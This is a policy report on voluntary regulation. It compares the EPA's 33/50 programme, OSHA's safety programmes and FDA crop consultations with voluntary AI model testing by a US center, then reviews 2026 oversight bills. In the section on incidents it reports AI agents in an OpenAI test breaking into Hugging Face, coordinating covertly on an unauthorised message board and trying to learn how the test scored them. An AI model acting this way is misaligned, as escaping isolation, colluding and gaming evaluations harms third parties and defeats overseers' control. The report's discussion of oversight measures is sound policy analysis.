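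Bad publicity had already changed some companies' behaviour. *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, published in *Resources*, describes an advertisement that named large polluters. The firms featured prominently went straight to the EPA and promised to do better.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011) point out in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* that companies chose their own targets under 33/50 and faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out later. The reward for joining was a certificate and a mention in the EPA's reports. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the agency stated in 1992 that a company would receive "no special scrutiny" if it stayed out and no relief from enforcement if it joined. The agency thereby gave up the kind of targeted threat that may have influenced some AI developers.

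In March 1991 the EPA first wrote to the 500 or so companies with the largest releases, and by the end of that summer it had invited about 5,000. EPA (1991) announced that more than 200 had committed by July. The agency sent another 2,500 invitations over the next three years. EPA (1999) counted 1,294 members in its final record of the programme. They made up 13 per cent of eligible companies but accounted for more than 60 per cent of the 1988 releases, because 64 per cent of the biggest polluters joined, compared with fewer than 14 per cent of the rest.

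Releases of the 17 chemicals halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule, from 1,496 million pounds to 748 million. By 1995 members had cut theirs by 64 per cent since 1988 and other companies by 40 per cent. The EPA's figures also show what each group was doing before the programme began:

| | 1988 (million pounds) | 1990 | 1995 | Change 1988–1990 | Change 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 935 | 743 | 338 | −20.5% | −54.6% |
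| Other companies | 562 | 522 | 335 | −7.1% | −35.8% |

Of the 779 members whose pledges the EPA could check against the 1988 figures, 186 missed their own targets. As a group, those 186 released slightly more in 1995 than in 1990.

### What the 1988 baseline hides

Suppose a company released 100 tonnes of the listed chemicals in 1988, 70 when the programme started and 50 at the end. It has met the 50 per cent target and qualifies for a certificate, but 30 tonnes of the reduction came before the programme started. After that, its releases fell by 20 tonnes, or 29 per cent.

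A second company, which never joined, also released 70 tonnes at the launch and 52 by the end, a fall of 18 tonnes. If the first company's releases would have fallen by the same amount without the programme, then the programme caused only two tonnes of its reduction. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences because it subtracts the outsider's change from the member's.

The two-tonne estimate may be too high. The first company may have ordered cleaner equipment in 1990 and joined because it knew its releases were about to fall. It would then have reached 50 tonnes without the EPA, and the whole gap would be a selection effect. The estimate could also be too low, because the EPA gave non-members the same technical information as members, which might have contributed to the second company's reduction from 70 tonnes to 52.

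Researchers try to reduce the first error by choosing better outsiders. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) explains one common method. Researchers use what is known about each factory before the programme, such as its size and industry, to estimate how likely it was to join. They then compare each member with an outsider that was about equally likely to join. This works only for differences that appear in the data, and an order for new equipment usually doesn't appear there.

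The EPA's own totals allow a rough version of the same subtraction. If members had cut their releases after 1990 at the same rate as other companies, they would have released about 477 million pounds in 1995. They actually released 338 million. The difference of 139 million is less than a quarter of the 597 million pounds that members cut between 1988 and 1995.

That probably still overstates the programme's effect, because the members were already cutting releases faster than other companies before anyone invited them to join. Their releases fell relative to those of other companies by about 7.5 per cent a year between 1988 and 1990, and by about 6.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 1995. On these totals, the programme did not speed up the members' relative decline in releases. It may have helped them sustain it, which would still be useful because companies tend to make the cheapest cuts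 first.

Other laws were also pushing releases down. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the United States was banning their production under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Releases of one of them, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, fell from 201 million pounds to under 25 million by 1995. The EPA answered that releases of the other 15 chemicals had also halved. But those chemicals faced new limits under the Clean Air Act, so companies had a reason to start early (Bi and Khanna, 2008, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*). The programme's measure also left out waste sent for recycling, so a factory could improve its figures by recycling more without using any less of the chemical.

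GAO, which later examined the pipeline programme, had already concluded in its 1994 review *Toxic Substances* that not all of the reductions could be attributed to 33/50, though it was harder to determine how many could.

### Why the studies disagree

The first major estimate, in Khanna and Damon's *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), was favourable. They studied firms in the chemical industry and modelled each firm's decision to join, to correct for self-selection. After this correction, membership was still associated with a statistically significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. It also lowered firms' current return on investment, which suggests that they were doing something that cost money, although it raised their expected long-run profitability. The largest effect found in a later review of voluntary programmes, in the magazine *Resources* (2007), was 28 per cent, for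 33/50.

A 2007 study by Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (not the Madhu Khanna of the first study) covered a wider range of industries and a longer period, from 1991 to 1995. It modelled the decision to join year by year and accounted for each firm's cuts before the programme and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. Bi and Khanna report that the effect then vanished, as would be expected if much of the earlier estimate came from firms that were already making cuts.

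In a 2006 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran excluded the two banned chemicals to avoid the ozone problem. She compared changes in individual factories' releases from before the programme to after it, again correcting for who joined. The programme's effect varied by industry and by whether the waste went into air, water or land. According to Griffiths and colleagues, membership did not lower releases in most industries. The Resources review mentions a recent study, most likely hers, in which members' releases went up.

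All of this work relied on a flawed count of members. The EPA listed a company as a member even if only one of its factories had taken part, and Gamper-Rabindran, who had no records for individual factories, had to assume that all of them had. Bi and Khanna obtained such records. The participating companies in their data owned 5,832 factories, of which 1,033 had joined. Earlier researchers had therefore looked for the programme's effect in a group where more than four out of five factories had not joined.

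With the right factories marked as members, Bi and Khanna found that members' releases fell 35 per cent faster each year than outsiders'. If outsiders cut releases by 10 per cent a year, for example, members would cut theirs by 13.5 per cent. After five years, releases of 100 tonnes would fall to 59 at an outsider and 48 at a member. Nearly all the effect came from factories that joined in the first year. Those that joined later did no better than factories that stayed out. In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) again found significantly faster reductions at member factories, and a weaker effect when they counted whole companies, as earlier studies had done.

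Vidovic and Khanna also obtained factory records and compared factories that had joined the programme with factories that had not joined but whose parent companies had. In their sample of 2,034 factories, the 126 that had joined cut their releases by 46.3 per cent between 1991 and 1995, and the rest by 42.8 per cent. After allowing for other differences, they found no reliable effect of joining.

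Their comparison is stronger because all the factories had parent companies willing to join. But a company that has promised the EPA a national reduction may clean up several factories, including some that never wrote to the agency. The programme would then improve both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the shared improvement. Their sample also came from publicly listed companies. Across all the factories of participating companies in the EPA's records, the gap was wider, at 52.3 per cent against 39.5 per cent.

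33/50 probably sped up reductions at some factories, mainly those that joined early, but by much less than the headline figure suggests. Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam found a significant effect even after allowing for industry and year. They and others also found that firms that had already undergone compulsory inspections were more likely to join and, once members, more likely to cut releases.

*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, which followed about 12,000 plants until 2013, provides some evidence of what members did in their factories. It found that while the programme lasted, members adopted more ways to avoid creating waste and more ways to recycle or treat it, even for chemicals that 33/50 did not cover. After 1995, only the recycling and treatment efforts continued, with more treatment and less recycling. The EPA had wanted the opposite, since a main purpose of the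 programme was to get companies to stop creating waste.

### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

Unlike the EPA in 33/50, OSHA exempts members of its Voluntary Protection Programs from routine inspections. The programmes are for workplaces with good safety records. An employer applies, and OSHA staff examine the site's safety system and visit the site before approving it. Inspectors still come after a death or a formal complaint. EHS Today reported that by 2009 the programmes had more than 2,200 worksites with over 800,000 workers.

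These sites are demonstrably safe, but it is hard to show that membership made them so. OSHA considers injury rates when it decides which sites to admit, so a member will compare well with the rest of its industry on its first day, before the programme has had time to affect safety. A fair test would compare members over time with similar sites that applied at the same time and were not admitted, or that never applied.

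GAO's first review of OSHA's voluntary programmes, in 2004, relied on weaker evidence. Its staff visited nine worksites, where employers and employees told them that injuries had fallen and that they got on better with each other and with OSHA. GAO concluded that the programmes appeared to have had many good results. The employers and employees may well have been right, but nobody knew what would have happened at their sites without OSHA, and nine sites could not show what had happened at the others.

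Five years later, GAO's *Improved Oversight and Controls Would Better Ensure Program Quality* was much less favourable. GAO staff examined the files on 30 member sites where someone had died between January 2003 and August 2008. After a death, OSHA's regional staff were supposed to review the site's safety system and decide whether it still belonged in the programme, but none of the 30 files recorded any action by them.

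Because some actions may have gone unrecorded, GAO also interviewed regional officials and read the separate inspection files. Some of the sites had broken safety rules in ways connected with the deaths, and one had seven serious violations. Some sites had stayed in the programme after they no longer met OSHA's definition of an exemplary workplace. The national office did not review whether its regions applied the programme's rules consistently, and it could not be sure that only qualified sites were members.

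The finding points to a failure of oversight by OSHA, which had promised these workplaces fewer inspections because it assumed they were safe, and then did not check that assumption when someone died. Deaths at 30 of more than 2,200 sites over more than five years are not evidence that members were unusually dangerous. But OSHA's programme reduced inspections even for bad employers, whereas a company that joined 33/50 for the publicity and did nothing was still inspected as usual.

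When GAO's report came out in June 2009, the U.S. Department of Labor announced that OSHA would fix the problems and evaluate the programmes. In August, OSHA's acting head, Jordan Barab, sent regional administrators a list of changes to make (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). The members' own association also supported GAO's recommendations and thought proper funding would address them, according to EHS Today's *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP*.

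One recommendation was to develop goals and performance measures. The programmes were by then more than 25 years old.

### FDA consultations on engineered crops

The FDA's arrangement is the closest of the three to testing an AI model before release. Since the 1990s a developer of a genetically engineered crop has been able to consult the agency before selling food made from it. The process has five steps:

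1. The developer contacts the FDA while it is still working on the crop, and they discuss what could go wrong, such as a new protein that causes allergies.
2. The developer tests the crop, usually by comparing its nutrients and natural toxins with those of an ordinary variety.
3. It sends the FDA a summary of the results.
4. FDA scientists read the summary and may ask for more.
5. If they have no further questions, the FDA writes to the developer to say so.

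The letter records the developer's conclusion that the food is safe and reminds the developer that it remains responsible for safety, but it does not approve the food.

Almost every developer of genetically engineered crops has taken part in the FDA's voluntary consultations. The Flavr Savr tomato was the first crop to complete the process, in 1994, and by September 2000 the FDA had reviewed data on more than 45 others. Unlike the 33/50 programme, which most eligible companies did not join, the consultations became a normal step in bringing a crop to market.

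The law helps to explain this. It is illegal to sell food that contains a harmful added substance, and the FDA can act against such food once it is on sale. Pelletier (2005) describes how the agency relied on this "adulteration" clause when it decided that existing statutes were enough to deal with unintended hazards. The FDA can also treat a new protein as a food additive, which needs approval before sale. A developer that skips the consultation therefore risks the FDA declaring its crop illegal after it has been harvested.

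A developer that does not fear the FDA may still want the agency's letter to reassure customers. Grain from many farms ends up in the same ship or mill, so one doubtful variety can spoil a large amount of food for everyone who handles it. Traders and food companies therefore have good reason to avoid a crop that the FDA has not looked at.

#### Two reviews of the FDA's work

Near-complete participation is weak evidence of what the FDA gets from a developer once the consultation has started. Two reviews examined this within a year of each other and reached rather different conclusions.

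GAO's *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002) reported that experts considered the range of safety tests adequate and that the FDA believed it was getting the data it needed. GAO suggested that the FDA check a random sample of the test data behind the summaries and be more open about how it reached its decisions.

Doug Gurian-Sherman was more critical in a 2003 report for the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group. He reviewed the summaries that developers had sent to the FDA. In six cases the FDA had asked for more information for its assessment, and in three of them the developer did not provide it, leaving the agency little choice but to finish without it. Three submissions contained obvious errors that FDA reviewers had missed. Some ignored known toxic compounds in tomatoes or substances in corn that interfere with nutrition, and others lacked the statistics needed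 to judge the results.

Six requests are too few to show how often developers refuse, and a missing answer does not mean a crop is dangerous. CSPI also had a stake in the findings because it wanted stronger regulation. Still, the three refusals show that when a developer declined a request during a consultation, the FDA could only continue with the information it had.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. GAO mainly asked whether the right kinds of test existed, while Gurian-Sherman asked whether developers had done them properly and reported them in full. Developers could have the right tests and still summarise the results carelessly. Both reviews also found a weakness in how test results passed from developers to the FDA. GAO wanted the agency to look at the underlying data, and Gurian-Sherman found mistakes that the agency would probably have caught if it had looked more closely.

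Neither could measure whether the consultations had made food safer. The FDA said in 2000 that it was confident the engineered foods on the market were as safe as conventional ones. If it was right, the consultations may have kept unsafe crops off the market, or developers may have produced few unsafe crops in the first place. Nearly every developer took part, so there was no group of non-participants for comparison. Long-term health monitoring would not have settled the question either, because the experts in GAO's review thought it was neither necessary nor feasible.

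#### The rule that never came

In January 2001 the FDA proposed to make notification compulsory. A developer would have had to notify the agency at least 120 days before selling a new engineered food, and the FDA would have published the submissions and its replies on its website.

The FDA never completed the rule. GAO reported that by July 2008 the agency had taken no action to do so because it believed voluntary notice was sufficient. Nearly all developers were already taking part, so the agency saw little to gain from a requirement. That reasoning is fair as far as participation is concerned, but weaker on the missing data, which was a problem with developers who took part. GAO recommended in the same report that the FDA publish the results of its early safety assessments, and the FDA agreed.

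### Where companies changed and where they only joined

The incentives that bring companies into a programme do not seem to make them do much more once they have joined. Resources compared voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, most of them on energy and climate. Strong incentives sometimes brought in nearly every eligible company, but the effect on each member was small, under 10 per cent in all the energy programmes and usually nearer 5. Denmark, for instance, refunded almost all of an energy tax to heavy users that signed an efficiency agreement, and reclaimed the refund if they broke the agreement. Studies estimated savings of 2 to 8 per cent.

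Such a programme can still be worthwhile, because 5 per cent from nearly everyone may add up to more than 30 per cent from a few. But Resources found it hard to recommend voluntary programmes to a government that wanted major changes in behaviour.

When incentives were weaker, membership was sometimes associated with no improvement or with worse performance. Griffiths and colleagues list several cases. Companies that reported to a voluntary federal register of greenhouse gases increased their emissions while others cut theirs. Gains among members of Climate Wise, an EPA programme, disappeared after a year or two. Members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own scheme, improved no more than non-members and may have improved less.

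Attention from a regulator has a better record. Griffiths and colleagues studied Tox-Minus, a programme that Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's largest polluters to join in 2007. Only 44 accepted. Air emissions fell significantly among the invited factories whether or not they joined, so the invitation seems to have mattered more than joining. Factories that joined made larger cuts than others in the pollutants that the Clean Air Act already regulated. This fits the finding that recently inspected firms did more in 33/50.

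Comparing members with outsiders can also miss part of what a government achieves. When a whole industry faces the threat of a law, as developers did in May 2026, members and outsiders may both improve, and membership will look useless even though the threat worked. Griffiths and colleagues describe another EPA programme in which the threat of regulation helped to explain reductions by both participants and non-participants.

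Clear goals probably help too, although the evidence is thinner. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes. Darnall blamed weak goals for the disappointing results and thought that some members "aren't really adhering to the goals" (quoted in Environmental Protection's *Study*, 2008). The 33/50 programme offers only slight support, since members with a target that the EPA could check cut their releases by 65 per cent, and members with vaguer promises cut theirs by 58 per cent.

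Economists could debate the effects of 33/50 only because every large factory had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not it had joined the programme. They could therefore identify a company that joined and did nothing. By contrast, OSHA had no performance measures for its programme, and the FDA saw only the summaries that developers chose to send.

The US center's position is more like the FDA's. Its five signatories include most of the leading American developers, so there are few similar companies to compare them with, and no law requires developers to report how often people get around their models' safeguards. Like the FDA's tally of consultations, the center's count of evaluations measures participation but not how participation changes what developers do.

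## Where the office is weak, and proposals to strengthen it

The US center has little money, no permanent director and no right to see a developer's records after an accident. It also has no founding statute, so any administration can reshape it. Members of Congress have proposed remedies for most of these weaknesses, but the most ambitious bills would give the new powers to other officials, and the center would still have to ask developers for access.

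### Ten million dollars a year

The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If a skilled tester costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and office space, the center's whole budget would pay for 25 testers and leave nothing for computing. The UK institute has about eight times the money and could employ about 200 testers at that cost.

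The center would also struggle to fill those posts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people able to test advanced models can easily earn more at private companies. He agreed that the center could use more money and said he hoped it could attract talented people for "tours of duty" in government.

Jay Obernolte's bill to put the center into law, H.R. 9363, would help a little. The June draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to vote the money each year. The bill would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns.

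Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million a year. According to the House Science Committee, he offered one amendment in committee to authorise that sum and another to let the center hire as many experts as its work required, but withdrew both. He said nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. That is a fair reason for caution about a tenfold increase, although the UK institute already spends about $80 million and has enough work to use it.

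The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The request suggests that OpenAI sees some benefit in government testing, though it may just prefer the center to the agencies that would otherwise test its models.

### Three directors in four months

Collin Burns lost the director's job after four days in April 2026, when the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term and later a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Fall resigned in July after three months, MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported.

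*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a Commerce Department official, Fall's appointment was interim from the start. If so, no director of the center since Burns has expected to stay. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while he looked for a permanent director, and in November he was still doing both jobs.

Burns's removal raises a hard question about whom the center should hire. Few people outside the large developers have trained an advanced model or spent months trying to break one's safeguards, and a director without that experience depends on what the companies say. But a former employee of a developer may go easy on old colleagues or hope to work with them again. Other developers may also worry about showing their secrets to someone who worked for a rival.

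Burns had given up his Anthropic shares, which removed the most obvious conflict. The center could also require its director to stay out of tests of a former employer's models. That would have been awkward for Burns, who had worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI and would have had to leave much of the center's most important work to a deputy. The rule would be easier for junior testers, since the center could assign them to other companies' models. The same rules would suit people hired for Kratsios's tours of duty, who would expect to go back to industry.

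The June draft of H.R. 9363 requires only that the director have suitable experience and qualifications. It has no rule about former employers, no fixed term and no limit on the reasons for dismissal, so the White House could remove another director as quickly as it removed Burns. A fixed term would make removal harder, although the vice chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board lost his job despite having one.

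### No right to evidence after an accident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the attack involved an unreleased model and began inside an OpenAI test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking.

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risks, examined the attack independently. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would score them. Investigators can establish this only from detailed records of the agents' actions, and OpenAI held most of those records.

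The US center has no power to demand evidence from companies, so if it studied the attack in private, it needed OpenAI's consent to see the company's evidence. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had "kept a low profile" on safety testing while companies disclosed a series of cyberattacks involving their models. The October guidance calls for companies to report such incidents, but reporting is voluntary.

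Obernolte cited the Hugging Face attack at the July hearing as proof that the center's mission was urgent, but his bill would not let the center investigate future attacks. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to investigate the causes of incidents by asking members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, Lau and colleagues reported. Those contacts could refuse to answer, just as OpenAI could refuse to answer the center.

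### A statute that keeps testing voluntary

The center's third name in three years shows how easily an administration can redirect it. H.R. 9363 would fix its existence and its duties in law for five years. (Even the June draft uses two names for it: the entry for the table of contents says "Standards" where the text says "Security".)

The bill would also strengthen the center's position within government. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The center seems to have played only a minor role when officials decided in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's models. Under the bill, its director would have had a right to take part in the discussions, but only if the White House had convened a formal process.

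Within 180 days, the center would have to publish a definition of the models it considers advanced enough to test, whereas the NSA's threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified. The center would also be allowed to share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries the law treats as adversaries. That permission would give it a clear legal basis for exchanging results with the UK institute.

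A future administration could still weaken the center without repealing anything. It could ask Congress for less money, or leave the director's post empty past the bill's three-month deadline, since the draft has no penalty for missing it.

One objection is that such a law could make stronger rules less likely, because Congress would appear to have dealt with the problem. The bill's ban on using shared information for regulation could also restrict a later regulator. Supporters can reply that any compulsory scheme would need experienced testers, and that the center can train them only if it survives. The five-year limit would also force Congress to revisit the question.

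### A duty to publish

A duty to publish could prevent another halt like the one in June 2026, when the White House told the center to stop releasing assessments. Under H.R. 9363, the director "may" publish an evaluation but does not have to, and needs the developer's consent to publish anything the developer shared. The director could cite the law in support of publishing, but would not break it by withholding an evaluation if superiors objected.

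A stronger version might require a summary of each completed evaluation within 90 days of the model's release, listing any serious faults and whether the developer had fixed them. The director could delay a summary that would help attackers but would have to tell Congress why. The June draft has no such provision and requires only an annual report to two congressional committees on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages.

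Developers might respond to a disclosure rule by offering testers less access. A company that lets testers read its internal monitoring records, as OpenAI did for the UK institute, accepts the risk partly because it has some control over what becomes public. But OpenAI and Anthropic themselves published faults after repairing them, so some disclosure is compatible with close cooperation. A rule that covered test results but not internal documents would preserve most of the developers' control.

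### Power to demand information

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have given the center some compulsory powers. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the center's director. The director would also have licensed the private auditors that large developers had to hire, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft authorised $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

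The two sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would certify the auditors under that bill, though Cybersecurity Dive described the center as doing so. The Under Secretary would also write the detailed rules and receive the incident reports.

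The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties as companies grow:

- **Every covered developer** reports critical safety incidents and publishes a report on each new model's capabilities and risks.
- **A large developer**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, also publishes and follows a safety plan, undergoes a yearly audit, and reports catastrophic risks from models it uses in-house.
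- **A very large developer**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, also has a licensed private organisation assess it continuously.

A company that breaks these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The reporting duty would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident. Even so, after the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

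Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a system slowed or shut down. An incident counts only if it happens outside "structured testing", and the system must be one the company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

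The FRONTIER Act would also replace improvised orders like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, although a secretary might still use export law by citing a different danger.

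#### The risk to candid sharing

A developer will choose its words carefully if it expects them to be used to justify an order against it. Engineers who now discuss unfixed faults with the center's staff might instead send a report that the company's lawyers have edited.

Congress could try to separate mandatory incident reporting from voluntary testing. Companies would have to send incident reports to the under secretary, while the center would continue testing with their consent, under H.R. 9363's promise that governments will not use what a company shares to regulate it. There is some reason to think this could work, because companies lend the safety board their specialists even though it can issue subpoenas.

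The promise could fail when a test reveals a serious danger, though. Suppose a developer voluntarily gives the center a model, testers find that it can disable a power grid, and the commerce secretary wants to issue an emergency order. The developer objects that the evidence came from information it shared under a legal promise, and the secretary answers that the test result is the government's own work. A court might agree with either. Congress could write an exception for imminent danger, but developers would then know that the promise didn't cover the worst findings.

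### Compulsory testing before release

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require NSA review of models before release and make the agency's recommendations generally binding. Developers would have to resubmit a model after substantial changes and hand over information about training, safety tests and launch plans. The NSA would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete a review, with a possible 30-day extension, MeriTalk reported.

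The bill would rule out Meta's current position, since no company could negotiate indefinitely or submit one model and withhold another. It would also make the NSA the main tester of models for biological and chemical dangers, an area where the center and the national laboratories have worked together since 2024.

The delay would depend on how many models needed review. Neil Chilson counted six releases in three months. At that rate, the NSA would be testing an average of two models at once if reviews took 30 days, and four if they took 60. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The deadline would limit the delay caused by a shortage of testers, but some models would be released without a completed review.

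Supporters can answer that companies already spend weeks testing a new model, so the government could work alongside them. They can add that all the American competitors would face the same wait. A foreign developer might not, because the NSA would have little power over a Chinese company that released its weights for anyone to download.

Doubts about technical ability are harder to answer than doubts about delay, because an evaluation shows only the minimum a model can do. Under a compulsory scheme, a result of "nothing found" would in effect be permission to launch, and customers might read it as proof of safety. The reply is that the government already makes such decisions. It did so in June with Fable 5, based on one company's report and without a settled procedure.

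It would also be hard to compel the extra help that developers have volunteered in past tests, such as the new configurations OpenAI's engineers built as results came in.

### Defence research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to use outside assessors for the cyber reviews under Executive Order 14409, so that the NSA no longer both writes the standard and applies it. It proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which universities and non-profits run under long-term government contracts. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

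These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Another assessor would add time and expense to a review that may last only 30 days, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. They would be less independent of the government, because the department would pay them to check the NSA, which is part of the department and wants the models for its own use.

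### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. A very large developer would choose one from a list of licensed organisations and let it see unredacted records at any time. The auditor would judge whether the developer's safety plan and controls were adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

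In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King favours this design because technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, expects competing auditors to improve their methods faster than a single government tester would.

Competition could also make auditors lenient, because developers that pay for their own audits have a reason to prefer lenient firms, and the firms want to be hired again. The bill tries to counter this with licences, a ban on material misrepresentations, and a yearly Government Accountability Office report on the auditors' independence. Licensing deters bad audits only if the under secretary has staff who can recognise them, so the shortage of testers would weaken this safeguard too. Gottheimer also argues that private organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government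 reviews.

Some in industry think audits already go too far. One critic quoted by Roll Call warned that an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put developers' trade secrets at risk. Confidentiality duties would reduce that risk, but an auditor with full access would still be an attractive target for thieves.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company, where they could watch a model develop and see systems that never go on sale. They could help the center learn about in-house models it would otherwise miss. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. But the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, and let evaluators warn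 the government without the company's permission, would make it harder for a company to remove an evaluator it found inconvenient.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights non-profit, asked the news agency what role government testing would have if companies hired their own evaluators. The center could repeat a sample of the private tests, much as the GAO wanted the Food and Drug Administration to check developers' crop data. It could also run the classified tests that most private evaluators cannot.

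### An industry self-regulatory body

Developers could also police one another. American stockbrokers do this through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission that writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. The AI companies that signed the September accord have agreed to meet regularly and set standards, but they have no comparable body that can punish them.

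An industry body could pay market salaries and draw on engineers who know the newest systems. But it could also write rules that suited its largest members and burdened smaller competitors, and meetings between rivals already carry antitrust risk. A statute could reduce both problems by requiring a public agency to approve the rules. That agency would need enough expertise to tell a sensible safety rule from a self-serving one, so the government would still have to pay for its own experts under self-regulation.

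### Where the bills stand

| Proposal | Main change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Puts the center into law and keeps testing voluntary | House Science Committee approved it on 25 June |
| Great American AI Act | Gives the center incident reports and the licensing of auditors | Sponsors split the draft into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Adds incident reports, private auditors and emergency orders | In committee, with a rewrite under way |
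| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lets Homeland Security order a shutdown | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | Requires NSA review before release | In committee |

In September, Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In late November, he still hoped to pass the summer legislation before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

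The main dispute is over state law. The June draft would have blocked states from regulating the development of advanced models for three years, which labour unions and consumer groups opposed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive. Ten days later she had not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Industry groups want a single set of national rules, so her version would remove much of what they stood to gain from accepting audits.

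The new Democratic majorities will probably favour stronger rules, but they cannot pass them alone. With 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override the veto.
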